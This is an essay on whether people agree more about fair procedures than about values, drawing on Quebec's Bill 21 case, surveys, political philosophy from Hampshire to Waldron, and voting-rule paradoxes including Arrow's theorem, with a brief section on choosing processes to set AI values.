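# Whether people agree more about fair procedures than about substantive values

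## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Many political philosophers and lawyers have thought that people who disagree about what is right can still agree on how to decide. Two neighbours who will never agree about abortion may still agree that parliament should settle the matter, or that a court or a referendum should. If that holds generally, a society can settle a dispute over values by choosing a procedure, and the losing side has a reason to accept the result. Such agreement is easier to believe in as an abstract idea than to find in an actual dispute, such as the one over religious symbols in schools.

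In June 2019 Quebec's legislature passed Bill 21, which bars public-school teachers, police officers, judges and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Supporters call this a defence of secularism in a province long dominated by the Catholic Church. Opponents call it discrimination, above all against Muslim women who wear headscarves (Los Angeles Times, *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols*, 2026).

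That dispute is about what to decide, but there is also a dispute about who decides. Quebec's legislators protected the law with the "notwithstanding clause", section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which lets a legislature keep a law in force for five years at a time even if it infringes certain Charter rights. Before the Supreme Court of Canada heard the challenge, the law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron said in CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) that the case had much less to do with secularism than with the conditions for suspending rights.

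The court ruled on 27 November 2026. All seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly invoked the clause, so teachers remain under the ban. The law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) describes how the judges split over their own role. Four of the seven held that a court may still declare that a law infringes rights while the clause protects it. A different majority of four declined to make such a declaration in this case. Three judges would have struck down the ban on teachers' symbols because the clause cannot override a separate guarantee of equality between the sexes.

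In Europe the same dispute also involves pupils, and more bodies could decide it. In *Mikyas and Others v. Belgium*, reported by Child in the City, three young Muslim women who had attended Flemish Community schools challenged a ban on visible symbols of belief. The European Court of Human Rights held that such a general ban does not in itself breach freedom of religion. According to Courthouse News, it also noted that the pupils knew the rules before they joined their schools. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a ban in 2020 because it singled out Muslim headscarves. The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Before the Constitutional Court another attempt to ban headscarves in schools* identifies the decisive issue in such cases as how much discretion courts leave to politicians. The European Union has legislated on equal treatment at work, but a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed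 out that it has no power to legislate on headscarves in schools.

### Where procedure ends and substance begins

A procedure is a way of reaching a decision, such as a vote, a court hearing, an expert ruling or a lottery. Substantive values are views about which outcomes are right or good. Voting is clearly procedural and views about headscarves are clearly substantive, but many cases fall in between.

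Ehrenberg (2003), in *Procedural Justice and Information in Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, gives the presumption of innocence as a hard case. It is a procedural rule because it governs how a trial runs, but it is much less neutral than the order of the opening and closing speeches. Anyone who defends it eventually has to say how much worse it is to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. Similarly, the notwithstanding clause is a rule about who has the last word, but people's opinions of it probably depend on how they weigh minority rights against the will of a majority. Ehrenberg cites the philosopher Michael Walzer for the general point that "no procedural arrangement can be defended except by some substantive argument." If Walzer is right, a disagreement about values can reappear as a disagreement about procedures.

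How far disagreement about values reappears as disagreement about procedures depends on why people value a procedure. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, starts from the view that only results count, so a fair procedure is one that reaches correct results at a reasonable cost. People who hold this view but want different results have good reason to want different procedures. Solum finds the view incomplete. People know the law and the facts imperfectly, general rules leave gaps, and everyone leans towards their own side, so even citizens who accept the same law will disagree about what it requires and need a procedure to settle the question. He concludes that a real chance to take part, with notice and a hearing, is a precondition of legitimate authority and matters beyond its effect on accuracy. People on opposite sides of a value dispute could share that reason for valuing a procedure,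 and the hope for agreement on procedure rests largely on reasons like it.

Ehrenberg keeps the distinction between procedure and substance because most people judge processes and results by separate standards. That is reason enough to keep it when measuring what people agree on. Robert Nozick, as Ehrenberg reads him, would remove the distinction by locating the justice of a situation entirely in the process that led to it.

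### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that people agree about procedures may mean any of three things. The first is procedural agreement, the degree to which people name the same procedure as the right one for a given decision. The second is decision acceptance, their willingness to go along with a decision, including one they opposed. The third is that people who called a procedure right still call it right after it has led to a decision against them.

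The English Montreal School Board led the challenge to Bill 21 for seven years, at a cost of more than $1 million, and lost. "We respect the decision of the court, but the advocacy continues," its chair, Joe Ortona, said in CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). The board accepted the decision without changing its mind about the ban. This decision acceptance is weak evidence of procedural agreement, since the board and the government had just spent years in court arguing over who should have the last word.

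Other opponents criticized the procedure itself. Michael Bergman, a lawyer on the losing side, said the ruling made the constitution "an empty shell", and the head of the National Council of Canadian Muslims called the Charter a "charter of suggestions", according to The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law*. They may have trusted the arrangement until the ruling went against them, or they may have objected to the clause from the start. Reactions after the ruling can't show which, so a test of this claim has to ask the same people the same question before and after the result.

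Polls that track shares of the public from year to year are a weaker substitute. In the Environics Institute's *Religion, Rights and the Role of the Courts* (2023), a survey of 5,300 Canadian adults, 44 percent of French-speaking Quebecers wanted the Supreme Court to have the final say when it finds that a law conflicts with the Charter, down from 51 percent in 2020. Support for the Court seems to have fallen while the challenge to Bill 21 was still before Quebec's own courts. But the drop was modest, and Breton's *Bill 21 and the Notwithstanding Clause* (2024) found that opinion among Quebecers as a whole had returned by 2024 to roughly where it stood in 2020. Among supporters of the federal Conservative Party, opposition to the notwithstanding clause rose from 47 to 56 percent over the same three years, apparently against their partisan interest, since Ontario's Conservative government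 was one of its main users. Environics could not tell whether these people were reacting to the clause or to government power during the pandemic.

Writers often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another, and this is easy to do with research on procedural justice. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed three decades of this work, including an early study in which John Thibaut and Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them. The descriptions left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer". A strong majority thought it fairest for a neutral third party to decide after advocates had argued each side. That is evidence of procedural agreement, at least among students considering disputes that were not their own. The review also covers the fair process effect, the finding that people accept decisions more readily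 when they judge the process fair. For example, litigants accepted an arbitrator's award more readily when they thought the hearing fair. This is evidence only of decision acceptance. One litigant may have found the hearing fair because she got to tell her story, another because the arbitrator knew the trade. The effect could therefore be strong even in a population whose members disagreed about what makes a process fair.

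Politicians also conflate the claims. When Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld Bill 21 in 2024, Premier François Legault presented the judgment as confirming the province's right to decide for itself, and added that there was a consensus because most Quebecers agreed with the law. Breton's figures show that the public is divided on both the ban and the override.

### Putting a number on agreement

To compare agreement across questions, pick two people at random and ask how likely they are to give the same answer. If a share *p*₁ of the population gives the first answer, *p*₂ the second and so on, the chance that both people give the first answer is *p*₁ × *p*₁, and the total is

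*A* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²

for a question with *k* possible answers. Ecologists use the same sum, under the name of Simpson's index, to describe how far a few species dominate a habitat. The shares in this table are invented, to show how the figure behaves.

| Question | Invented split (%) | Chance that two people agree | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value question, such as whether schools may ban religious symbols | 60 / 40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
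| Should everyone be heard? | 95 / 5 | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Which of four voting rules should we use? | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Whether people seem to agree more about procedure depends on which procedural question is compared with the value question. Agreement is 0.52 on the value question, 0.905 on whether everyone should be heard, and 0.30 on the voting rules. A writer could therefore pick a comparison to support either conclusion, but neither comparison would be fair.

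Part of the trouble is the number of options. Two people choosing at random among *k* answers agree with probability 1/*k*, and no split can produce a lower figure. That floor is 0.5 for two options and 0.25 for four, so adding options lowers the figure mechanically. If the four voting rules fall into two families, with the two most popular rules in the same family, asking the same people which family they prefer gives a 70/30 split. The figure rises from 0.30 to 0.58, though nobody has changed their mind. One correction is to divide the agreement above the floor by the distance from the floor to complete agreement. This gives 4 percent for the value question, about 7 percent for the voting rules and 81 percent for "should everyone be heard?" The voting rules are now slightly ahead of the value question, whereas they were far behind on the raw figures.

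The level of detail in the question matters at least as much. Hardly anyone opposes letting people be heard, just as hardly anyone would oppose schools treating children of all faiths fairly. In the Environics survey, both main answers about religion began with the words "Governments should remain neutral", but respondents disagreed about what neutrality requires. Support for a value can change with the details. According to Breton, 51 percent of Quebecers backed the general principle of neutrality without visible symbols, 57 percent (in 2022) backed a ban on the hijab for officials such as judges and police officers, and 44 percent backed a ban for teachers. Support for a procedure can change in the same way. Americans in one study that MacCoun reviews strongly preferred the traditional twelve-person unanimous jury, but for shoplifting they preferred a judge or a smaller jury.

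In a Leger poll of 1,521 Canadians in April 2026, 40 percent supported the use of the notwithstanding clause in general and 39 percent opposed it (Knight 2026, *Liberal voters more likely to support use of notwithstanding clause than Conservatives*). When asked about using it pre-emptively, before any court has ruled, 31 percent were in favour and 46 percent against. A gap between Liberal and Conservative voters on the general question disappeared on the pre-emptive one. The chance that two respondents gave the same answer is 0.36 for both questions, counting undecided as an answer. This figure measures how concentrated opinion is, so the direction has to be read from the shares. Only 8 percent of respondents called themselves very familiar with the clause, so many of these answers may not be firmly held.

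A fair comparison therefore holds the number of options and the level of detail constant. The Environics survey comes fairly close, because the same people answered one question about religious neutrality and two about who decides. The next table is calculated from its published shares, counting only respondents who chose one of the two main answers to each question.

| Chance that two people agree (2023) | Canada outside Quebec | French-speaking Quebecers |
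|---|---|---|
| Should the state not interfere with religious practice, or keep its staff from displaying religion? | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Should Parliament or the Supreme Court have the final say? | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Should governments have the power to overrule the courts? | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Outside Quebec, agreement on who should have the final say is a little higher than agreement on religious symbols, and agreement on the override is a little lower. Among French-speaking Quebecers, agreement on procedure is no higher than agreement on religious symbols with either wording. The two procedural questions are nearly the same, since a government that can overrule the courts has the final say. But 26 percent of French-speaking Quebecers sided with Parliament on the final say, while 36 percent sided with governments on the override. Changing the wording shifted the result about as much as changing the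 topic from values to procedure did.

These figures slightly overstate agreement on procedure compared with agreement on religion, because the table leaves out people who didn't choose an option. Outside Quebec, 28 percent had no opinion on who should have the final say, while 17 percent chose neither approach to religion or gave no answer. The figures also come from one survey in one country, on a question many people find obscure, and they can't show whether anyone would accept a ruling they disliked.

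### Why the answer matters for AI, and the regress

The comparison matters for artificial intelligence because of indirect normativity, which means specifying a process that will determine an AI system's values instead of specifying the values themselves. A developer who writes one view of headscarves into a system used in many countries takes a side, but one who lets a public process settle the matter can hope to defend that process to both sides. For that to work, people would have to name roughly the same process, live with a system whose values went against their own, and still consider the process right afterwards. If they agree no more about processes than about values, a developer who picks the process also takes a side, though less visibly.

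Another difficulty is the regress of procedures: choosing a procedure requires another procedure, which someone must choose in turn. Canadians disagree about religious symbols, so they ask who should decide. Under the Charter, the answer includes the notwithstanding clause. Federal and provincial politicians agreed on that clause in a bargain in the early 1980s, when the provinces feared too much influence from Ottawa and the judges. One can then ask who entitled those politicians to make that bargain. In the 2026 case, the question of who decides came back to the judges, who had to rule on the extent of their own powers and split four to three.

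In practice, people stop appealing to higher-level rules when they reach a bargain, a custom or an old document that nobody wants to reopen. Moving up a level helps only if people agree more there than at the level below. The invented shares above show how easily they can seem to, just because questions tend to get vaguer at higher levels. Wherever people stop, someone still has to justify choosing that rule over the others. On Walzer's view, the justification will be substantive, and the people who lost the original argument are free to reject it.

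## Philosophical arguments for and against agreement on procedure

Walzer's view implies that people can rarely agree on procedure alone, because anyone who defends a procedure must eventually appeal to a value that someone else rejects. The English philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought there was one exception. He argued that people with opposed moralities will never agree about which outcomes are just, but that nearly all of them recognise that a fair decision requires hearing both sides.

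### Hampshire's case for hearing the other side

During the Second World War, Hampshire worked for British intelligence and interrogated Ernst Kaltenbrunner, an SS leader who shared responsibility for the Final Solution. Abramovich (2019) recounts in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil* that this was one of the experiences that convinced Hampshire that people are as capable of evil as of good. Hampshire remained a socialist, but he stopped believing that history had a direction. His theory of justice in *Innocence and Experience* (1989) doesn't depend on people's values converging.

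Hampshire (1996) restated the theory in *Justice Is Conflict*, a pair of lectures at Harvard. He traces the differences between moralities to imagination, which he ties to memory, language, ritual and attachment to particular places. Imagination makes people different from one another, and most of them want to stay different. Their ideas of a good life grow out of it, and often form as a rejection of somebody else's idea, as some monastic ideals did in reaction to the splendour of the Church. So Hampshire expects conflict over values to be permanent. But he thinks people in any country reason in much the same way when they weigh evidence for and against a claim.

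Hampshire bases his argument for a shared procedure on institutions that a society can't do without. Almost every organised society needs a body to judge between rival claims, for example over property or status. It also needs a council to debate policy, such as whether to go to war, and an inquiry into what went wrong after a defeat or a failed harvest. All of these weigh contrary arguments. Lawyers call this principle *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), and Hampshire held that a procedure that violates it is unjust everywhere, whatever anyone thinks about the good life.

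The only other necessary condition is an institution with recognised rules. The rules themselves are accidents of history. Hampshire's example is the duel. People have always felt a difference between Pushkin's death in a duel and Marlowe's in a pub brawl, because the rituals of the duel gave both duellists the same chance.

Hampshire's last step is to argue that even people whose morality has no place for fair procedure have reason to care about it, because they already practise it. On his account, children watch adults argue and learn to conduct the same argument silently, so anyone who decides by weighing pros and cons is holding a hearing in his head. Hampshire called this "a kind of transcendental argument", meaning one that starts from something everybody does and works back to what they must accept in order to do it. In an interview with Sheehy, *Sir Stuart Hampshire*, he added that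 even fanatics recognise the value of this process, since they too have to weigh policies.

*Innocence and Experience* also has a simpler argument from fear. People of every morality count massacre, starvation and torture as evils. Hampshire thought the unrestrained drive to dominate causes more of these evils than anything else, and that every party therefore has a reason to accept at least fair negotiation.

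Neither of Hampshire's arguments establishes as much as he needs. A reviewer of the later book version in The New York Review of Books lists the kind of evidence Hampshire offers for universality: absolute monarchs have ministerial councils, popes have ecclesiastical courts, and dictators have to listen to their generals. But a dictator who asks two generals whether to invade hears two sides of a question without hearing the people he is about to invade. His council shows that rulers want good advice, which is a matter of prudence. A norm of fairness would require him to listen to the people who stand to lose, and the habit of weighing pros and cons doesn't oblige him to do that.

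The argument from fear is most persuasive to people who expect to be victims. Hampshire told Sheehy that Hobbes was fundamentally right about why institutions exist, and that a strong man who is confident of winning won't need them. He had no argument to offer a group that says "accept this or we shall kill you", and could only reply that most people are not like that.

Nearly everybody can agree that all sides should be heard, but this principle would settle very little even if everyone accepted it. Hampshire conceded in the lectures that people dispute the forms and arenas of argument as much as they dispute substantive justice. The quarrel over Bill 21 in Quebec was much closer to a choice among voting rules. Both a legislature and a court can hear opposing sides, so the principle doesn't determine which of the two should have the last word.

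Hampshire's explanation of why people accept decisions they dislike has little to do with the principle. He wrote that respect for a process can coexist "as a matter of habit" with detestation of its outcome. In his view, people come to respect institutions through long use, and cling to them because they are their own. If he is right, people may accept an old court's rulings without agreeing on what makes the court fair, and they may be less willing to accept the results of a new procedure. Hampshire also allowed the losing side to resist a policy that it finds overwhelmingly evil. Each side will judge that by its own morality, so the exception is most likely to apply where people disagree most about values.

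### Rawls and the two kinds of consensus

Hampshire was arguing mainly against the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religions and moral outlooks could support the same political order. He distinguished two kinds of agreement. A *constitutional consensus* covers the political procedures of democratic government, including the vote, freedom of political speech and association, and whatever else elections and legislation require. An *overlapping consensus* is broader because it also covers matters such as freedom of conscience, equal opportunity and the distribution of wealth. It is deeper because it includes agreement on the ideas underlying the rules, above all the idea of citizens as free and equal persons.

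In a country with only a constitutional consensus, a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist accept the election result but may disagree about whether the state must leave each of them free to worship or not to worship. With an overlapping consensus they agree on that freedom too, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. Rawls thought an overlapping consensus was possible. He derived his principles of justice from an imagined choice by people who don't know who they will be, but whether the principles could gain a consensus is a separate question. It depends on whether the outlooks that would flourish in a society already living by those principles would support them. A poll of people brought up under other institutions is therefore only indirect evidence of whether such a consensus is possible.

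In his 1993 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* in The New York Review of Books, Hampshire objected that Rawls obtains agreement by deciding whose views count. Rawls had written that any reasonable balance of political values gives a woman a qualified right to abortion in the first three months, and that a doctrine which denies this is to that extent unreasonable. Hampshire replied that "reasonable" here means reasonable by liberal standards, so people who disagree are excluded from the consensus by definition. He proposed relying on process instead, writing that "Outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be."

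### Cohen's parity argument

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen replied in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994). He accepted that modern democracies will always contain incompatible moral outlooks, but denied that this makes agreement on justice any harder to reach than agreement on democratic procedure. He argued that if people who disagree morally can still agree on a fair democratic process, they can also agree on some matters of substance. He defended this claim by examining what a democratic process requires, what it rules out and why anyone would want one.

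Everyone agrees that democracy requires votes, and most defenders of pure procedure add freedom of political speech, because a process that silences some views is unfair to the people who hold them. But a citizen who cares about fair influence has the same reason to worry about money in elections or about voters who were poorly educated. Agreement on an open process therefore involves some agreement on campaign spending or education, which look like substantive questions.

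Cohen's best example is a constitutional amendment that requires everyone to worship on Sunday. Suppose citizens agree only on democratic procedures, and the amendment passes by those procedures. Everyone can still vote, and opponents remain free to campaign for repeal. Yet some citizens believe God requires them to worship on another day. Cohen thinks they would more readily consent in advance to a process that ruled out this result. Guaranteeing freedom of worship lowers the stakes, which makes it easier to agree on the procedure.

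A defender of pure procedure can answer that the example only shows which procedure is fair in a religiously divided country, perhaps a supermajority rule. Cohen says this "gives away the game". If people prefer the supermajority rule because it protects worship, they agree on the procedure because they agree that freedom of worship matters. The dispute over the notwithstanding clause probably has the same structure.

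Democratic procedure also limits outcomes. A democracy admits practically every adult on equal terms, and someone who accepts that can't consistently argue, inside it, that some people's interests count for less. The procedure therefore excludes laws that only such an argument could support. Here Cohen could draw on Hampshire himself, who held in *Innocence and Experience* that slavery, royal absolutism, unregulated factory labour, the exclusion of women from fair opportunities and the unlimited accumulation of fortunes are unjust everywhere. None of these judgments is a rule for settling disputes, so Hampshire's theory includes more agreement on substance than his slogan about processes suggests.

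Finally, Cohen gives two reasons why it is reasonable for people to insist on a hearing, without claiming that they are the only ones. People hold convictions that oblige them to speak about public affairs, and equal political standing gives public recognition to their equal worth. But convictions also oblige people to pray and to speak about nonpolitical matters, so the first reason supports religious liberty as well as the vote. Cohen thinks the second supports equal opportunity and even Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

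This last inference is the weakest in the article. Many people who value an equal vote think that a decent minimum income is enough to recognise everyone's worth. Cohen reaches a stronger conclusion because he begins with a rich idea of democracy as an open exchange of reasons among equals. A citizen who regards elections as a truce between hostile camps can accept the results without accepting anything as demanding as the difference principle. The argument about worship doesn't have this problem, because even that citizen wants to know what the other side could do to him if it won.

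Cohen also says that he means agreement on procedural *values*, the standards people use to judge a procedure apart from its results, and not agreement on *practices*, such as proportional representation or judicial review. Two people can support the same practice for unrelated reasons, one because she trusts judges and the other because the judges currently agree with him. People might therefore agree more about practices than about values of any kind, and the parity argument would not show otherwise. This possibility doesn't help Hampshire much, though, since he had already conceded that people dispute the practices.

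Another, more intuitive objection to Cohen is that people often say, truthfully, that they would tolerate an outcome they find objectionable if they had a fair chance to make their case. He replies that this shows fair procedure is an important political value, but not that it is the only fundamental one. He is right about justification, but a person who lives with a law she thinks wrong is letting the procedure outweigh her view of the outcome, at least for now. An argument about justification doesn't settle how many people do this or on which issues.

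Because the thesis is conditional, it also implies that if people can't agree on substance, they can't agree on procedure either. Cohen names three camps that could accept it. Egalitarian democrats like him think that people can agree on both. Communitarians fear that moral diversity undermines both kinds of agreement, so they resist the diversity. A nihilist accepts the diversity and the parity between procedure and substance, and concludes that people can't agree on either. The parity alone doesn't settle whether Cohen or the nihilist is right. French-speaking Quebecers agreed on who should decide no more than they agreed on religious symbols, which is consistent with both positions.

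Cohen, drawing partly on the political scientist Robert Dahl, gives one reason to hope that agreement on how to decide may produce agreement on substance over time. Dahl observed that public opinion in stable democracies has tended to move towards the idea that people are intrinsically equal. Cohen suggests that this happens partly because parties need to win elections. Socialist parties began the century as parties of industrial workers, found that workers were not a majority, and had to address all citizens as equals to win. This is a plausible account of parties, but a party can broaden its appeal without changing what its voters believe.

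### Waldron's exemption for majority rule

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron came closer than Hampshire or Cohen to saying that procedures are as disputed as everything else. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that citizens disagree in good faith about justice, rights and fair procedure, but still need laws. According to *waldron law and disagreement*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, he compares their position to the "battle of the sexes", a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Each side prefers its own law but would rather have the other side's than none.

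This shows why people need a decision, but not how they should make it. Waldron favors majority voting. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber, 2002) quotes his reason, that counting votes equally is "a way of respecting persons" and more than a convenient way to get things done. Waldron concludes that judges should not overrule legislatures in the name of rights, because a judge's view of rights is one more contested view. On this reasoning, Quebec's legislature was entitled to the last word on Bill 21. Opponents could still ask why the majority that counts is Quebec's and not Canada's, and a majority vote can't settle that until somebody has decided who votes.

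The charge against him is that he exempts majority rule from the disagreement he finds everywhere else. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, gives it the sharpest form, as a conflict between three claims that Waldron seems to hold:

- Political power is legitimate only if it has some basis to which nobody can reasonably object.
- People can reasonably disagree with every view of what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires.
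- A law has authority when a majority passes it, after deliberation, through a process that is fair to all citizens.

The first two claims together imply that no political power is legitimate, a position known as philosophical anarchism. The third is that some political power is legitimate. Estlund grants that Waldron never states the first two in these words, but argues that Waldron's case against judges depends on them.

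Waldron replied that perhaps a citizen has a duty to obey only laws that can be justified to her, while the state has a right to enforce majority decisions even against people who reasonably reject majority rule. Estlund's answer seems decisive. If the state may coerce people over their reasonable objections, it could have enforced the best laws from the beginning, without a vote.

Estlund himself would give up the second claim, because he thinks some objections to democratic authority are unreasonable even when they come from people who are neither mad nor wicked. Thomas Christiano, in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, also questions that claim. He argues that it isn't clear whether so much disagreement is reasonable, and that if some of it isn't, Waldron has not refuted those who call certain views of justice unreasonable. Eisgruber likewise denies that disagreement alone creates a duty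 of neutrality. These replies preserve the authority of democracy, but they are open to Hampshire's complaint about Rawls, that somebody has to decide which dissenters count.

People who agree that a procedure must be fair still have to choose among fair procedures. A coin flip between two options is perfectly fair to everyone, and so is a lottery that draws one voter and enacts her choice. Nobody wants to make laws in these ways, so Estlund infers that fairness can't be the whole reason for preferring majority rule. Waldron responds that majority voting gives each person a greater chance of deciding the result than the lottery does, while keeping the chances equal.

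That is true under an assumption about how other people vote. Take a group of *n* people, with *n* odd, choosing between two options, and suppose that each of the others independently backs the first option with probability *p*. Under majority rule, one person's vote decides the matter only if the others split evenly. With *m* = (*n* − 1)/2 people on each side, the chance of that is

C(2*m*, *m*) × *p*ᵐ × (1 − *p*)ᵐ

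where C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of ways to divide the others into two equal camps. In the lottery the chance is simply 1/*n*.

| Group size | Coin flip | Lottery | Majority rule, *p* = 0.5 | Majority rule, *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.080 | 0.000013 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.025 | practically 0 |

When opinion is evenly balanced, majority rule gives each voter a better chance of deciding the outcome than a lottery that draws one ballot at random, as Waldron says. If nobody knows anything about *p*, the probability that another voter favors a given option, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a voter's chance under majority rule averages exactly 1/*n* in a group of *n*, the same as in the lottery. In a large group split 70 to 30, a voter's chance is far lower under majority rule than in the lottery. The smaller side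 also has almost no chance of getting its way by majority vote, but would have a 30 percent chance in the lottery. A member of a lasting minority could therefore prefer the lottery on Waldron's own criterion.

Estlund also objects that the criterion favours tiny legislatures, since everyone's chance of being decisive shrinks as the assembly grows. He asks why that chance should matter so much, when the coin flip shows nobody any disrespect.

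Waldron (2014), in *Five to Four*, later listed the usual defences of majority decision, which are that it is efficient, that it tends to find the best answer, or that it respects political equality. People who hold different defences will disagree about majority decision as soon as the majority seems likely to be wrong. He was writing about courts, which also settle their disagreements by voting, as the Canadian judges did over Bill 21.

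### Which premises evidence can test

Surveys cannot settle some of these disputes, such as whether an objection to majority rule is reasonable, or whether someone who weighs pros and cons in private thereby owes his opponents a hearing. Cohen's parity claim is also mostly about which conclusions follow from which premises.

Hampshire's claim that all societies recognise a duty to hear the other side is empirical, and he supports it with examples chosen to fit. A test would have to ask whether people in different cultures want the losing party to be heard, not just whether they want a ruler who takes good advice. His belief that people can respect a process while hating its result is also testable, as is the further suggestion that familiarity produces this respect. If it does, people should respect an old procedure more than a new one when both give similar people the same unwelcome result.

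Cohen's argument depends on two empirical claims. He assumes that people withhold consent from a procedure when it threatens something they hold sacred. An experiment could test this by varying what is at stake while keeping the procedure the same. He also suggests that long practice of democracy spreads the idea of equality. Testing that would require following countries over decades, though surveys such as those the political theorist George Klosko has used can show how widely citizens share democratic principles now.

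Estlund describes Waldron's thesis of pervasive reasonable disagreement as partly empirical and partly moral. The empirical part is easier to check, because it only requires asking the same people about rights and about procedures. If they are as divided about procedures as about rights, Waldron's preference for majority voting is itself one of the disputed views.

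## Voting rules that give different winners and the problem of choosing among them

Waldron's case for majority voting is easiest to follow when there are two options, because "the majority" then has only one meaning. With three options, several rules could be seen as giving the majority what it wants, and they can pick different winners from the same ballots.

Suppose 100 voters are choosing among A, B and C. From best to worst, 40 voters rank them A, C, B, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, B, A. Under plurality, which Britain uses for general elections, each voter names one option, and A wins with 40 votes. Under a runoff, the two options with the most first-choice votes, A and B, go to a second round. C's supporters move to B, which beats A by 60 to 40. But C is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. It beats A by 60 to 40 and B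 by 65 to 35. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one (the Condorcet rule) would therefore choose C, even though it has the fewest first-choice votes.

There is a case for and against each result. A is the most common first choice, but 60 voters rank it last. B wins a final round with a clear majority, but 65 voters would rather have C. No majority would trade C for any one other option, but 75 voters have a different first choice.

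### Putting the rules themselves to a vote

The group might try to settle the matter by voting on the three rules. If every voter knows how the others will vote and cares only about which option wins, the 40 who want A will rank plurality first, because it elects A, and the runoff last, because it elects B. Every other voter will likewise rank the rules in the same order as the options they elect.

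| Rule in use | Vote on the options | Vote on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 40, B 35, C 25: A wins | Plurality 40, runoff 35, Condorcet 25: plurality wins |
| Runoff | B beats A, 60 to 40 | Runoff beats plurality, 60 to 40 |
| Condorcet | C beats A, 60 to 40, and B, 65 to 35 | Condorcet beats plurality, 60 to 40, and runoff, 65 to 35 |

If the group holds a second vote to choose among the rules, whichever rule it uses for that vote wins. A further vote on how to hold the second one settles nothing either, because the same pattern of rankings recurs at each level.

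Koray and Slinko, in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, give a similar example with 19 voters and four rules, each of which elects a different option and then elects itself in the vote on the rules. Their fourth rule is the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. They also prove that this happens because, when every rule elects a different option, the vote on the rules is the original vote with the options renamed. Most familiar rules are *neutral*, meaning that the names of the options don't affect which one wins, so each of these rules elects itself.

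The stalemate depends on having all three rules on the ballot. If the choice is only between plurality and the runoff, 60 of the 100 voters prefer the runoff, so it would win even under plurality. If the choice is between the runoff and the Condorcet rule, the Condorcet rule wins by 65 to 35. A chairman who proposed comparing the rules two at a time would already be using the Condorcet rule, even if the proposal sounded neutral.

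The example also assumes that voters have complete knowledge and vote honestly, but complete knowledge gives some of them a reason not to. C's 25 supporters know that an honest plurality vote will elect A, the option they like least. If they voted for B instead, B would win with 60 votes, and plurality and the runoff would elect the same option.

The copying also breaks when voters are unsure how others will vote. A voter then can't tell which option each rule would elect, so she has to judge the rules by how they would treat her on average, and people on opposite sides may agree. It can also break when voters value a rule for its own sake. Suppose 11 of A's 40 supporters think it wrong to elect an option that most people rank last, and so put the Condorcet rule first. The first choices are now 36 for the Condorcet rule, 35 for the runoff and 29 for plurality, and the Condorcet rule wins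 under all three rules. But if 11 of C's supporters value a simple ballot and put plurality first, plurality has 51 first choices and wins under every rule. In a close contest, a few people can decide which rule is chosen, depending on what they think is fair.

Koray and Slinko mention a model by Houy in which people judge rules only on their merits, for example by rejecting dictatorship even when it would benefit them. They expect a better theory to include both this motive and self-interest. Laboratory experiments can address how many people have each motive.

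### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings has every property one would want. Take at least two voters and at least three options, and look for a rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem says that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
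- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y, whatever they think of other options. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
- There is no dictator, a voter whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Plurality fails the independence condition in the 100-voter example. It places A above B by 40 to 35. If C's supporters had ranked B first, C second and A third, no voter would have changed their ranking of A against B, but B would lead A by 60 to 40.

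Head-to-head majorities do better here, since they rank C over B over A without contradiction. With other voters, however, they can form a cycle that gives no ranking. If one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The theorem shows that whoever picks a rule for every possible case has to give up at least one of its conditions. It doesn't explain why the three rules disagreed about the 100 voters, or show that all rules are equally bad. People may disagree about which condition to give up, but the theorem doesn't measure how many do. If everyone in a group thought independence was the least important condition, they could agree on a rule without contradicting Arrow. The theorem also covers only rules that work from rankings. Range voting, in which voters grade each option and the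 highest average wins, collects more information than rankings do, and its critics object to collecting it.

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, connected Arrow's conditions to the choice of a voting rule. He called a rule universally self-selective if it elects itself whatever the voters' preferences and whatever other rules are on the ballot. He proved that, with three or more options, dictatorship is the only universally self-selective rule among neutral rules that elect any option everybody ranks first.

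The Borda count can fail to choose itself when voters use it to choose between voting rules. In one example, three voters rank five options. The first two rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. The Borda count elects *b*, everyone's second choice, while a dictatorship of the first voter would choose *a*. The first two voters prefer *a* to *b*, so if the three use the Borda count to choose between these two rules, the dictatorship wins by two votes to one.

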